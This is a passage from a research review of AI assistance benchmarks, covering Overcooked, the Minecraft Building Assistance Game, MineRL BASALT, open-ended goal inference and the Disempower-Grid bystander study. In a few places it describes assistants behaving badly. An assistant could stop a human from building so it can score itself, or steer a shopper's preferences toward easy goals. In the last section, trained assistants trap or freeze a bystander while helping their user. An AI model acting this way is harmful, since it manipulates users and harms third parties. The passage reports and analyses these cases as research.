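| Jha and colleagues | CEC with extra training on each layout | – | E3T | CEC agents |
| Zhang and colleagues | CECP | CECP | CECP | CECP on adaptability, frustration and interference |
| Kang and colleagues | State blocking | State blocking | State blocking | State blocking |

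The tests agree best when one method is far ahead. On Coordination Ring, state blocking scored 316 in cross-play and the runner-up 175, a gap large enough that even substantial error in the test would not change which method came first. Differences between the other methods are smaller, so their order is less reliable. A developer choosing between E3T and CEC from Jha and colleagues' cross-play results would have picked the partner that people liked better but made less soup with.

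Even the same test can produce different results in different laboratories. CEC beat fictitious co-play in Jha and colleagues' cross-play tests. In Kang and colleagues' tests, it lost on Counter Circuit, 52 to 107, and on average over the four layouts where the methods differed most. One difference is that Jha and colleagues trained every method for 3 billion timesteps, whereas Kang and colleagues trained CEC for 3 billion and fictitious co-play for 30 million. The longer training would seem to favour CEC, so training time alone can't explain the reversal.

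Results from ordinary self-play show how large such differences can be. On Forced Coordination, agents trained by Gessler and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues both scored about 200 when paired with themselves. With strangers, Gessler's agents averaged 138 and Kang's averaged 10, although the two teams used related software and broadly similar training algorithms. A new method that improved cross-play by 128 points would look like a breakthrough, so comparing cross-play scores across papers is close to meaningless unless the set-ups match.

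Kang and colleagues tuned their own method separately for each layout, using their test results there, but mostly used the other methods' official implementations unchanged. This doesn't make their human results wrong, and their method's lead in cross-play is too large to attribute to tuning without further evidence. But a comparison by a team that wasn't testing its own method would be more convincing.

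### What the kitchens leave out

Every soup counts equally toward the shared score however the players made it, but people prefer some ways of making it to others. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, built an Overcooked agent with three controls, one each for delivering dishes, putting onions in pots and plating soup. A person can set each to "discourage", "neutral" or "encourage". Each training episode used random rewards or penalties for these three jobs, so a single agent learned to play in many styles.

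In the first experiment, 59 people compared this agent with an ordinary self-play agent while the controls were hidden. In the second, participants found their partners more effective and more enjoyable when they could use the controls to dictate the partner's behaviour. An agent could therefore deliver as much soup as another and still be the worse partner if it kept taking the job the person wanted.

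These preferences concern how the players divide the work of making the same soup. No version of Overcooked described here gives the players *varied personal goals*. No player is cooking for a guest who hates onions, for example, or decides halfway through to make a sandwich instead. OvercookedV2 hides the recipe from one player, which resembles the unknown $\theta$ of the assistance game, but the software draws the recipe from a short list and neither player has any reason to prefer one recipe over another.

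No version includes tasks outside cooking either. The $10^{17}$ kitchens differ in layout, but the task is always to fill the pot, plate the soup and deliver it. An agent that handles all of them has shown that it can adapt to new layouts. The game can't test whether the agent could help someone pack a suitcase, so researchers who want other tasks have to build other games.

The studies also don't test *long acquaintance*. In the later ones, people spent between 45 seconds and a few minutes with each partner. In the 2019 study, each person kept the same agent for five layouts, which is still short compared with living with an assistant. Carroll and colleagues saw players adjust to their partners' quirks within a single game, so weeks of practice could change the scores a great deal. A rigid agent might do better as its owner learned its routes, or its owner might get tired of stepping aside.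 Zero-shot coordination excludes practice together by definition, so it would cover only a household assistant's first meeting with its owner.

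## The Minecraft Building Assistance Game: helping with a goal the assistant cannot see

In Overcooked, both players know the team wants soup, but an assistant in someone's home usually has to work out what the person wants while already helping. Researchers had studied this problem for years as an assistance game, but only in tiny worlds. Laidlaw and colleagues describe these as small flat grids with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. An assistant can easily update a probability for every possible goal when there are ten, but this becomes impractical when the goal is something like a house, which can vary in hundreds of details.

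In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG), a 2025 environment, a person builds a house from a plan, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help.

### The block world and its houses

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig up and place cubes of material. It runs too slowly for training, so the team wrote a simplified simulator about 100 times as fast. The simulator can connect to a running copy of Minecraft, which lets real people play with the same assistant.

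The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing one of ten block types, including air. At each timestep, the human and the assistant can each do nothing, move one cell in any of six directions, break a block or place one. Placing a block requires choosing both a cell and a block type, so there are many possible actions. Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000, of which placing and breaking account for about 12,000. The total also seems to include handing blocks to the other player, which matters only in a version of the game with limited supplies. Most of these actions are impossible at any given moment, usually because the cell is out of reach.

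The houses come from CraftAssist, an earlier Minecraft project whose researchers asked people to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger houses to fit the grid and kept separate sets for training and testing. The human sees the house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game.

The figure of $10^{400}$ possible goals counts arrangements of blocks, and 400 cells with ten options each would already allow that many. The goals used are the houses in the dataset, which are far fewer. The assistant can't rely on memorising them, since it meets new ones in testing, but it can learn that houses tend to have floors, straight walls and roofs.

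Both players earn a reward when the blocks get closer to the blueprint. Let $d(s,\theta)$ be the *edit distance*, the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current state $s$ into the house $\theta$. If $s'$ is the state after both players have acted, the reward is

$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta).$$

A correct action earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. (The published formula has the two terms the other way round, but the text makes the intended sign clear.)

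### A short episode

Suppose the blueprint is just a row of three stone blocks and one glass block, and the person builds from the stone end.

| Step | Human | Assistant | Distance left | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 4 | |
| 1 | Places first stone | Moves closer | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | Places second stone | Waits | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | Walks along the row | Places third stone | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | Keeps walking | Places a fourth stone (wrong) | 2 | −1 |
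| 5 | Breaks the fourth stone | Waits | 1 | +1 |
| 6 | Places glass | Waits | 0 | +1 |

The rewards add up to 4, the starting distance. Any finished house gives the same total, no matter who did the work or how many mistakes they corrected. The assistant has a reason to help only because later rewards count for less (each step multiplies them by 0.95) and because the episode ends after 1,500 timesteps even if the house is unfinished. The reward doesn't measure the human's effort, so the researchers count the human's place and break actions separately.

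By that count, the assistant in this example saved the person no actions. She would have placed four blocks alone, and with help she placed three and broke one. If the assistant had stopped after the third stone, she would have needed only three actions.

Now suppose the assistant thinks the last block is stone with probability $p$. Placing stone earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average at that step, which is positive only if $p$ is above one half. The human's workload gives the same threshold. She needs two actions in total if the guess is right and four if it is wrong, compared with three if the assistant waits. (One passage in the paper's appendix gives 0 instead of −1 for a wrong block type, which would make guessing cheaper.)

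### Why ordinary reinforcement learning built almost nothing

The team first tried *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant plays many simulated games, and training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. With PPO, the assistant easily learned to build a house it could see. When it couldn't see the house, it learned to leave nearly all the building to the human.

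An untrained assistant places blocks roughly at random, so its chance of being right is far below one half. Laidlaw and colleagues think the clearest signal early in training is that placing and breaking blocks loses points, and the assistant stops doing both. To improve, it would have to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, using a very noisy score. The score also includes the human's points, so a wrong block from the assistant and a right one from the human cancel out. Even a guess with a 70% chance of being right loses a point three times in ten.

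The researchers tried to make the score less noisy by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They also added a training signal for choosing the right block type. Their best PPO assistant built 7% of the house. They warn that rewarding only the assistant's own actions could be dangerous, because it gives the assistant a reason to stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

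### Predicting the house, then planning

AssistanceZero, the team's own method, extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that reached superhuman level at Go and chess. AlphaZero chooses moves by *tree search*, simulating many continuations from the current position and favouring moves that turn out well. The rules of chess determine what each move leads to and who wins, but in MBAG the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a house that the assistant can't see.

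AssistanceZero uses predictions for both. A neural network with memory takes in the episode so far and has four outputs, or *heads*:

- The *policy head* gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The *value head* estimates the total reward still to come.
- The *goal head* gives, for every cell, a probability for each block type in the finished house.
- The *human-action head* gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

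Before each move, the software runs a series of short simulations, 100 in training and 20 in testing. Each starts from the current history $h$ and picks the assistant action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations that tried $a$, $N$ is the number of those simulations, and $\pi$ is the probability the policy head assigns to $a$. The second term shrinks as the search repeats an action, so the search tries other actions too. The constant $c$ sets how much weight the search gives to $\pi$.

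The software then draws a human action from the human-action head, works out where the blocks would be, and estimates the reward from the goal head. If the goal head gives stone an 80% chance in some cell, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The simulation continues until it reaches a situation the search hasn't visited, where the value head estimates the remaining reward. After all the simulations, the assistant favours the actions the search tried most often.

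During training, the software has the real blueprint and a record of what the simulated human did, so it can correct the two prediction heads directly, without relying on the noisy score. The policy head learns to copy the search's choices, and the value head learns to match the rewards that followed.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 episodes with unfamiliar houses and a cloned human model.

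| Assistant | House completed | Human model's place and break actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers tested it without search, using only the policy head, so its advantage doesn't come from extra computation before each move. In a smaller test, a version without memory built nothing useful, presumably because it couldn't use the human's earlier actions as evidence about the rest of the house.

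### Eight simulated builders

Those results depend on the program that plays the human. The team built eight human models and compared them with recordings of five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. In half of the 18 recorded episodes, the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

Two of the models learned only from the reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three were behaviour clones, one trained on the solo episodes, one on the episodes with a helper, and one on both. The last three used *piKL*, which combines a behaviour clone with tree search and comes from earlier research on strong, human-like game play.

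The researchers used *cross-entropy* to measure how well each model predicted real people's actions. This is the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the person's next action, so lower is better. According to the instructions published with the code in PyPI's *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, they trained the clones and piKL models with one of the five people left out and tested them on that person. They also measured how much of a house each model could build alone in a given time. The table shows the two reward-based models and the versions of the other two types that learned from all 18 episodes.

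| Builder | Cross-entropy on people building alone | Built after 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 9% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a cross-entropy of 1.89 means the clone typically gave about a 15% chance to what the person did next, which is good with 20,000 actions to choose from. Spreading the probability evenly over all 20,000 would score about 9.9. The PPO model predicted people worse than that because it was nearly certain about the next action and often wrong.

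The reward-based models were too fast because they were trained to finish as quickly as possible. The AlphaZero version lost 0.2 points for every timestep it spent doing nothing. Real builders look around, compare their work with the blueprint and put blocks in the wrong place, none of which helps to maximise the reward. The PPO model included some randomness to approximate noisy rationality, but it was still about three times as fast as people in the first three minutes.

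The clones had the opposite problem, predicting single actions best but building far too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the slowness to small errors adding up, the usual weakness of clones.

piKL corrects the clone with planning. It uses the search formula above, with the clone's probabilities as $\pi$ and the real blueprint to calculate rewards. In effect, it looks for a policy that maximises

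$$\text{expected reward} - \lambda \times \text{distance from the clone's policy},$$

where a larger $c$ in the search formula corresponds to a larger $\lambda$. The search steers the simulated person back to useful work after a mistake, while the clone keeps the choice of work human-like.

piKL matches human speed partly because of tuning. With $c$ = 10, the model finished 39% of the house in three minutes. With $c$ = 50, it finished 21% and predicted people slightly better. The researchers chose $c$ = 30 because it predicted people fairly well and built at about their speed. The close match at three and five minutes therefore shows that the method can reproduce human speed, which the clones couldn't do, but it isn't an independent prediction.

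Another weakness of the model is that piKL plans as if the other player will do nothing. A real person might start a roof and walk away because the assistant has finished roofs before. piKL can copy some of this behavior from the episodes with a helper, but its planning doesn't account for help.

To find out which human model was most useful for training, the team trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with reward-based models did worst. The clone had the lowest prediction error, but the more useful models here were those that also behaved realistically over a whole episode. This comparison is biased, though, because three of the eight test partners were piKL models. Real people tried only one of the eight assistants, so it is unknown whether people would rank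 the assistants the same way.

### Sixteen people building houses

For the human study, Laidlaw and colleagues used an assistant trained with the piKL model that had learned from all 18 episodes. They compared it with an assistant built roughly the way companies build chatbots. The second assistant first learned to continue 10,000 simulated building sessions without seeing the blueprints, much as a code-completion tool learns from existing code. The researchers then fine-tuned it to imitate the expert helper from their recordings. They searched 540 combinations of settings for the best result, but the assistant had only nine episodes of expert help to copy. They left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next step for chatbots, because it would have required judging single moves, and there is no obvious way to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up.

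In simulation, the piKL human model needed 245 actions when it built alone. The fine-tuned assistant reduced that by 4 actions and built about 3% of the house, while the AssistanceZero assistant reduced it by 66 (27%) and built 26%. This test favoured AssistanceZero, which had trained with the same human model.

Sixteen people tested the assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues explain on the project's website that each participant got a different house and built it five times, first for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an experienced human player. The researchers varied the order of the conditions between participants to spread out the effect of practice. They didn't tell participants which assistant they had, or whether the three helpers differed.

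On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. Laidlaw and colleagues say in one place that AssistanceZero is nearly as helpful as the expert, but acknowledge a sizeable gap in another. The second description fits better, because AssistanceZero's rating is only about 60% of the way from the fine-tuned assistant's to the expert's.

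Participants also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Laidlaw and colleagues chart this reduction but do not give the exact number. The evidence is moderate because it comes from 16 people and a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and is easier to pass than a two-sided one.

Participants liked how the assistant responded to corrections. In one example, it had built the walls one block too tall. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the rest. It also dug out a foundation after a person marked the outline, and finished a roof that someone had started.

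Simulation correctly predicted which of the two AI assistants would do better in the human study. *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the work, had already claimed that AssistanceZero helped simulated people more than assistants trained by imitation did. The prediction was easy, because in simulation AssistanceZero built a quarter of the house and the other assistant built almost none. Comparing two assistants with similar simulated scores would have been a stricter test of the human model. Simulation also could not have predicted the gap between AssistanceZero and the human expert, because the simulated comparison had no counterpart to the expert.

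### Many possible houses, one simple preference

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted goals that were complex but structured, like human preferences in other areas. With $10^{400}$ possible goals, nobody could guess the right one by chance, but that doesn't show that the person's preferences are rich. A 400-digit door code has just as many possible values, and the only preference involved is to get every digit right.

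Like the door code, a blueprint has only one correct answer, in this case for each cell. Every cell counts the same, so a hole in the roof counts no more than a missing block at the bottom of a wall. Someone designing their own house would care a lot about some parts and hardly at all about others. They might want the roof to match the chimney but not mind which material is used. A blueprint can't represent that preference because it has to name the material in advance.

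Participants did not choose what to build. Each one copied a stranger's house design from the CraftAssist project, and had already built it four times by the last condition. They could not change the design partway through, so the assistant could treat everything they did as evidence about a single, fixed target. When participants broke a block, either the block was wrong or their hand had slipped. In real use, someone might also break a block because they had changed their mind, which the assistant had never seen in training.

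Players in MBAG also cannot talk to each other. This makes helping harder in one respect, because a sentence such as "make the roof out of oak" would tell the assistant what material to use in dozens of cells. It makes helping easier in another, because the assistant does not have to interpret vague or changing requests. According to Meta AI (2019), the CraftAssist platform let players and assistants communicate by text chat. *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?* (2019) gives the example of a player who interrupts the building of a tower to ask for every other block in red.

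Conversation alone wouldn't fix the problem with blueprints. In the Minecraft task used in *BAP v2* (Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues, 2025), one player tells another in chat how to build a target structure, so the goal is still fixed. *MineNPC-Task* (2026) instead bases its tasks on what expert players chose to do while playing together.

Using blueprints still makes sense because they let the researchers measure exactly how far a house is from completion and compare four conditions on the same task. If participants had designed their own houses, it would be hard to tell whether an assistant had saved them work or led them to build a different house. The study is fairly good evidence that an assistant can infer a detailed, fixed target from someone's actions, but much weaker evidence that it can help people who are still deciding what they want.

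### Later uses and the plan for language models

Few people seem to have built on the environment itself. The clearest case is a demonstration by Gensyn, a company that runs a network for training AI models on other people's computers. In *Introducing BlockAssist*, players build with an assistant that follows the AssistanceZero design, and the recording of each finished episode is used to train an updated version. This could eventually show how an assistant adapts to one person over weeks, which the 16-person study couldn't. So far the announcement includes a leaderboard but no measurements of how much the assistant helps.

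Other researchers still use very small sets of goals, as in Lazarski and Fisac's two-shape block task. In one test in *MindZero* (2026), a simulated person puts together two blocks of particular colours while a helper tries to infer which ones. Small worlds make it easier to check an assistant's reasoning, but the results can't show whether the method would work when the goal is to build a house.

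*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to help with unfamiliar goals. In its construction task, the two partners see different views of the goal and can talk. A language model interprets the conversation, infers what the person is trying to do and plans, while conventional software checks that each move is physically possible. People finished in fewer steps with this partner than with an agent trained by reinforcement learning on many pairs of goals, and they trusted this partner more. The comparison didn't include AssistanceZero.

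Laidlaw and colleagues hope to use assistance games to train chatbots. In their proposal, the players' actions are chat messages and the state is the conversation so far. The hidden goal is a written task description taken from a large collection. A language model, possibly fine-tuned on real chats, plays the user. Another language model uses the description to judge whether the assistant completed the task. For a coding assistant, the goal could instead be a set of tests that the program has to pass.

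They expect such an assistant to ask clarifying questions, because it scores better if it finds out early what the user wants. They also expect it to deceive less, because an assistant that only convinces the simulated user that the work is done would still get a low score from the judge, who knows the real task.

This plan makes the simulated user as important as the human model was in MBAG. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar design with 283 people. They trained one assistant with a language model told to act like a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, a step that Laidlaw and colleagues mention as a possible extra. The judges could see the user's goal, but the assistants couldn't. People preferred the first assistant to the untrained original 51% of the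 time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the second to the original 58% of the time, a modest improvement.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also uses an assistance game, with goals written in ordinary language. Its assistant uses one model of the user to decide what to ask or do, while a different program plays the user in the tests. AssistanceZero's task in MBAG's main simulated comparison was easier because it helped the same human model it had trained with.

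## Test settings with open-ended goals, changing preferences and bystanders

In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, the person has one of more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, keeps it until the end, and shares the world only with the assistant. Real requests are often too vague to turn into a blueprint, people revise them along the way, and other people may be present. Several teams have built settings that drop one or two of the game's assumptions.

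### Minecraft tasks with no programmed score

MineRL BASALT, a competition that took place in 2021 and 2022, asked teams to train agents for Minecraft tasks that came with a paragraph of English and no reward function. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed four:

- find a cave;
- make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it;
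- build a pen beside a village house and lure a pair of animals into it;
- build a house in the style of the village without damaging anything.

Nobody knows how to write a formula for "scenic", and the designers thought many requests to assistants have the same problem. If Alice tells her assistant to buy a diamond necklace, not realising that she then couldn't pay her rent, the assistant should point this out before buying it, but no programmer can list every such case in advance.

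At the time, researchers mostly tested methods for learning from people on games that already had a score. According to VentureBeat's *BASALT Minecraft competition aims to advance reinforcement learning*, a typical study removed the score, trained an agent with human feedback, and then used the old score to grade it. Shah, Wild and colleagues objected that the goal in such games is too obvious. In Pong, a player either returns the ball or loses the point, so there is little else to aim for. Even agents driven only by curiosity tend to score well on Atari games without ever receiving a reward.

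One of their examples is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Earlier researchers had given it the same reward, log 2 (about 0.69), at every step, whatever it did. It still reached about a third of an expert's score, because it could collect more reward only by staying upright longer, and staying upright goes with a high score. A method that had learned nothing from people would therefore have looked about a third as good as an expert.

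The designers also worried that researchers using older benchmarks could tune their methods against the true score, by trying many training settings and keeping those that raised it. Someone teaching an agent to make pretty waterfalls has no such score, so results from those benchmarks probably overstate how well the methods would work on real tasks. BASALT had no true score to tune against, so its organisers could let teams use almost any method, including writing their own reward function. They banned only extracting extra information from the simulator.

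The objection about sensible goals also applies to Overcooked, where the goal is always to make soup. In *BEDD* (2023), a later dataset from the competition, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues similarly argue that human feedback isn't critical for working out the task in most standard benchmarks.

### How the BASALT entries did

Paid judges read the task description, watched recordings of two agents and picked the one that had done better. A rating system called TrueSkill converted thousands of these choices into a score for each agent on each task. The organisers rescaled the scores so that the average entry scored 0.

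About 300 people registered in 2021, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report these results for the three winners and for the behaviour-cloning agent that the organisers supplied as a starting point:

| Task | KAIROS | Obsidian | NotYourRL | Supplied clone |
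|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS won because of its performance on the waterfall task. Without that task it would have come fourth, and on the other three it was barely distinguishable from the supplied behavioral cloning baseline. The retrospective says that a second round of judging might have reordered the top three. No team made much progress on the house-building task. Even on the cave task, which was the easiest, the best agents succeeded far less often than people do.

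The winners of a competition about learning from human feedback used little of it. KAIROS trained an image classifier on about 82,000 labelled pictures and a navigation program on recordings of human players, and wrote most of the remaining behaviour by hand. Obsidian relied entirely on imitating the recordings.

The team NotYourRL planned to learn a reward from human judgements of short clips, but ran out of time and generated the judgements automatically, always ranking human play above the agent's. The learned reward predicted these judgements more than 80% of the time on every task. It didn't visibly improve the agent's behaviour, however, so the team submitted an imitation agent instead. None of the top teams used live feedback from people, although the rules allowed ten hours of it.

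Human judging also made progress harder to track. The public leaderboard, based on too few comparisons, ranked the teams completely differently from the final leaderboard. TrueSkill scores depend on which agents take part, so scores from 2021 and 2022 can't be compared.

For 2022 the organisers supplied pre-trained models and expected teams to fine-tune them, according to *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Fine-tuning from Human Feedback*, a description published by NeurIPS, the AI conference that hosted the competition. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) reports that they again ranked entries by human judgement. *BEDD* then turned the tasks and recordings into a standing benchmark. The 2021 scores are now five years old and are a poor guide to what current models could do on the same tasks.

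BASALT is a better test of understanding a vague request than of assistance. The agent works alone, and the judge only watches a recording and never uses the house the agent builds. Every judge also worked from the organisers' paragraph, so the goal was vague but the same for everyone. In their 2021 proposal, the organisers hoped for later versions in which agents would work out what players on a public server were building and help with it.

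### Goals written as sentences

A shopper who asks for cake ingredients may specify a vanilla cake for 12, add "no dairy" when the assistant asks about allergies, and only later mention a brand. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce *open-universe assistance games*. In these games, the person has a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation, rather than a single hidden goal from the designer's list. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has met.

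Nobody can calculate exact probabilities over every sentence a shopper might say. The team's method, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), uses language models to approximate them:

1. After each exchange, a model reads what the shopper said and the existing candidates, and writes new candidate sets of goals. One might be "vanilla cake for 12, no dairy". The model may include goals that the shopper only implied.
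2. The software samples 30% of the possible pairs of candidate sets and asks a model which of the two is more likely, given the conversation. A clear winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If both seem equally likely each gets a win, and if both seem equally unlikely each gets a loss.
3. With $w$ win points and $l$ loss points, a set's estimated win rate is $(w+1)/(w+l+2)$. The software also calculates a variance, which falls as the points accumulate.
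4. Sets with a win rate of at least 0.85 and a variance of at most 0.02 count as likely enough to act on. The software drops sets that lose too often.
5. Another model sees the conversation and both the likely and the doubtful sets. It then searches the shop, changes the basket, pays, or asks another question.

If the no-dairy set clearly wins its first three comparisons, it has six win points, a win rate of 7/8 (0.875) and a variance of 0.012, so the assistant can start looking for oat milk. If it had clearly lost one comparison, it would need eight clear wins to reach a win rate of 0.85. In a simpler version of GOOD, a model just picks the most likely set.

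The win rate reflects a language model's judgments, not the probability that the shopper wants these things. The model reads the same conversation for every comparison, so more comparisons lower the variance without adding evidence. For example, if the shopper hasn't mentioned allergies, twenty comparisons reveal no more than one does about whether the shopper has any.

A small test measured ranking goals separately from coming up with them. It used 30 multiple-choice questions and treated each answer as a possible goal. When the correct answer was among 20 candidates, pairwise comparison found it every time, while prompting a model directly found it 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to write the candidates itself, pairwise comparison fell to 33%, compared with 37% for answering from the full question. GOOD therefore had no advantage in coming up with the right goal, which is the open-ended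 part of the problem.

### Simulated shoppers and real raters

The main experiments covered grocery shopping, a household robot in a simulated home, and two kinds of Python programming. GPT-4o-mini simulated every user from a written profile, such as one for Zoe, a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy who loves lemon drizzle cake. Other language models graded the conversations, actions and results.

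Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with an assistant that read the whole conversation and one that read only a summary. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat both on the final task, at a somewhat higher cost per round. The differences were larger for the robot and for coding than for groceries, where many baskets would satisfy the same shopper. The comparison favours GOOD, because it had seven configurations and the other assistants had one each. GOOD also scored far higher on interpretability, but the grading rules penalised any assistant that kept no visible list of goals, so that result was almost certain in advance.

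The only real people involved were raters recruited online, who scored some of the baskets, action lists and conversations against the same profiles. Their average scores for each method correlated with the language model's at 0.99 for grocery baskets and 0.85 for the robot's actions. This supports using the language model as a judge, but it doesn't show that real shoppers would talk like Zoe or be happier with GOOD's basket.

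The experiments also barely tested changing goals, which had motivated the framework. The assistant learned more about the user during these conversations, but the user's preferences mostly stayed the same. Zoe's allergy and her love of lemon drizzle were in her profile before the first message, and she only had to reveal them. One robot profile included a wish for a warm drink and a later wish for someone to clean up after it, but both were there from the start.

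### Preferences that change, and preferences that help changes

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) does let preferences change, in a purely mathematical setting. For example, a person might want coffee, tea or juice each morning. She knows which drink she wants and presses a button. The assistant sees which button she pressed, but doesn't know what she wants. It serves a drink, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this for $T$ mornings.

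The researchers measure the pair's performance against the best fixed plan that anyone could have chosen in hindsight, meaning a rule for which button to press for each wish and which drink to serve for each button. If that plan would have earned $B$ in total and the pair actually earned $G$, their *assistance regret* is

$$R = \alpha B - G.$$

The pair aims for a fraction $\alpha$ of the ideal. The paper gives fast learning algorithms for $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, about 63%. Their regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, apart from constants and logarithms, so the average shortfall per morning shrinks towards zero. If the two agree on a code beforehand, the rate improves to $\sqrt{T}$. If a widely held conjecture about computation is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game.

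The wishes can change in any order, but the guarantee has two conditions. The person has to follow the algorithm written for her, which real people won't do. The sequence of wishes also has to be fixed before the first morning. Her wishes can still change with her mood, the season or a doctor's warning about caffeine, but they can't depend on what the assistant did. If the assistant serves tea by mistake and she likes it enough to want tea from then on, the guarantee no longer applies.

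The researchers prove that the second condition matters. Suppose she has three possible wishes but only two buttons, and an adversary picks each day's wish after seeing all the previous days. Each button can lead to at most one drink with a probability above one half, so there is always a wish that the pair will meet at most half the time, and the adversary picks it. In hindsight, the rarest wish came up on at most a third of the mornings, so a fixed plan for the other two would have succeeded on at least two thirds. The pair therefore falls at least $T/6$ short of the best plan, however long they practise.

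This is a worst case, since people's tastes don't shift in order to defeat their assistants. It also uses $\alpha = 1$. With three wishes, 63% of two thirds is 42%, so the example alone doesn't rule out the weaker guarantee. A version with five wishes and four buttons narrowly does, because 63% of four fifths is just over half. The proof shows that a method that works for wishes fixed in advance can't simply carry over to wishes that respond to help, but helping someone whose tastes respond may still be possible.

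Responsive preferences are probably common. Ma and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Slovic's work on how people construct preferences while being asked about them. A shopper may have no view on frosting until the assistant suggests lemon, and may then want lemon because of the suggestion. This makes it unclear what a test should count as success. If the basket matches her wishes at checkout, the assistant may have helped her very well, or it may have talked her into whatever was in stock.

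The reward in an open-universe assistance game doesn't distinguish between these. It counts the current goals that the assistant has met, and the assistant's actions can affect which goals come next. An assistant trained directly on that reward could therefore score higher by encouraging many easy goals. GOOD isn't trained this way, so the reward gives it no such incentive. A designer who did train an assistant on the reward would also need to measure what the shopper wanted before the conversation, or whether she still liked the cake a week later.

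### A bystander on a small grid

An assistant can also do exactly what its user wants and leave someone else worse off. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) introduced Disempower-Grid, in which a user, a bystander and an assistant share a 5 × 5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and bystander are programs that follow planned routes to target squares. Each scores a point on arrival and gets a new target. The assistant can move boxes, and its training rewards it only for helping the user.

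It has no need to know where the user is going. Its main objective is to increase the user's *empowerment*, a measure of how much her choice of move affects where she ends up. In the version that the researchers calculate,

$$E = \sum_a \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,\log \frac{P(s \mid a)}{P(s)},$$

where $a$ is her first move, $|A|$ is the number of moves she has, $s$ is the square she occupies three steps later, and $P(s)$ is the chance of that square averaged over all first moves. To see how it works, look just one step ahead and use base-2 logarithms. If four moves lead to four different squares, she has 2 bits of empowerment. If boxes block two directions, two of her moves leave her standing still, and she has 1.5 bits. With boxes on all sides she has none.

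The researchers also trained assistants to help the user reach her actual target. They call this objective goal inference, although according to their appendix the assistant can see the target. With either objective, they say the assistant *disempowers* the bystander if the bystander's empowerment over an episode is lower than it would be with an assistant acting at random.

In the layouts with the largest losses, one assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's target, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the target for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage and stayed in it. A third left a bystander trapped in the corner where he had started, since freeing him would not have helped the user. The most powerful assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, and did so whenever he tried to move near the user.

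Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the assistant harms the bystander, though the proof is little more than adding up gains and losses. Suppose the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander more often than a random assistant would. If the total harm from these actions exceeds everything the bystander gains elsewhere, the bystander is worse off overall. The experiments address the harder question of whether trained assistants choose such actions.

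| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses: user's empowerment as objective | Bystander loses: user's target as objective |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
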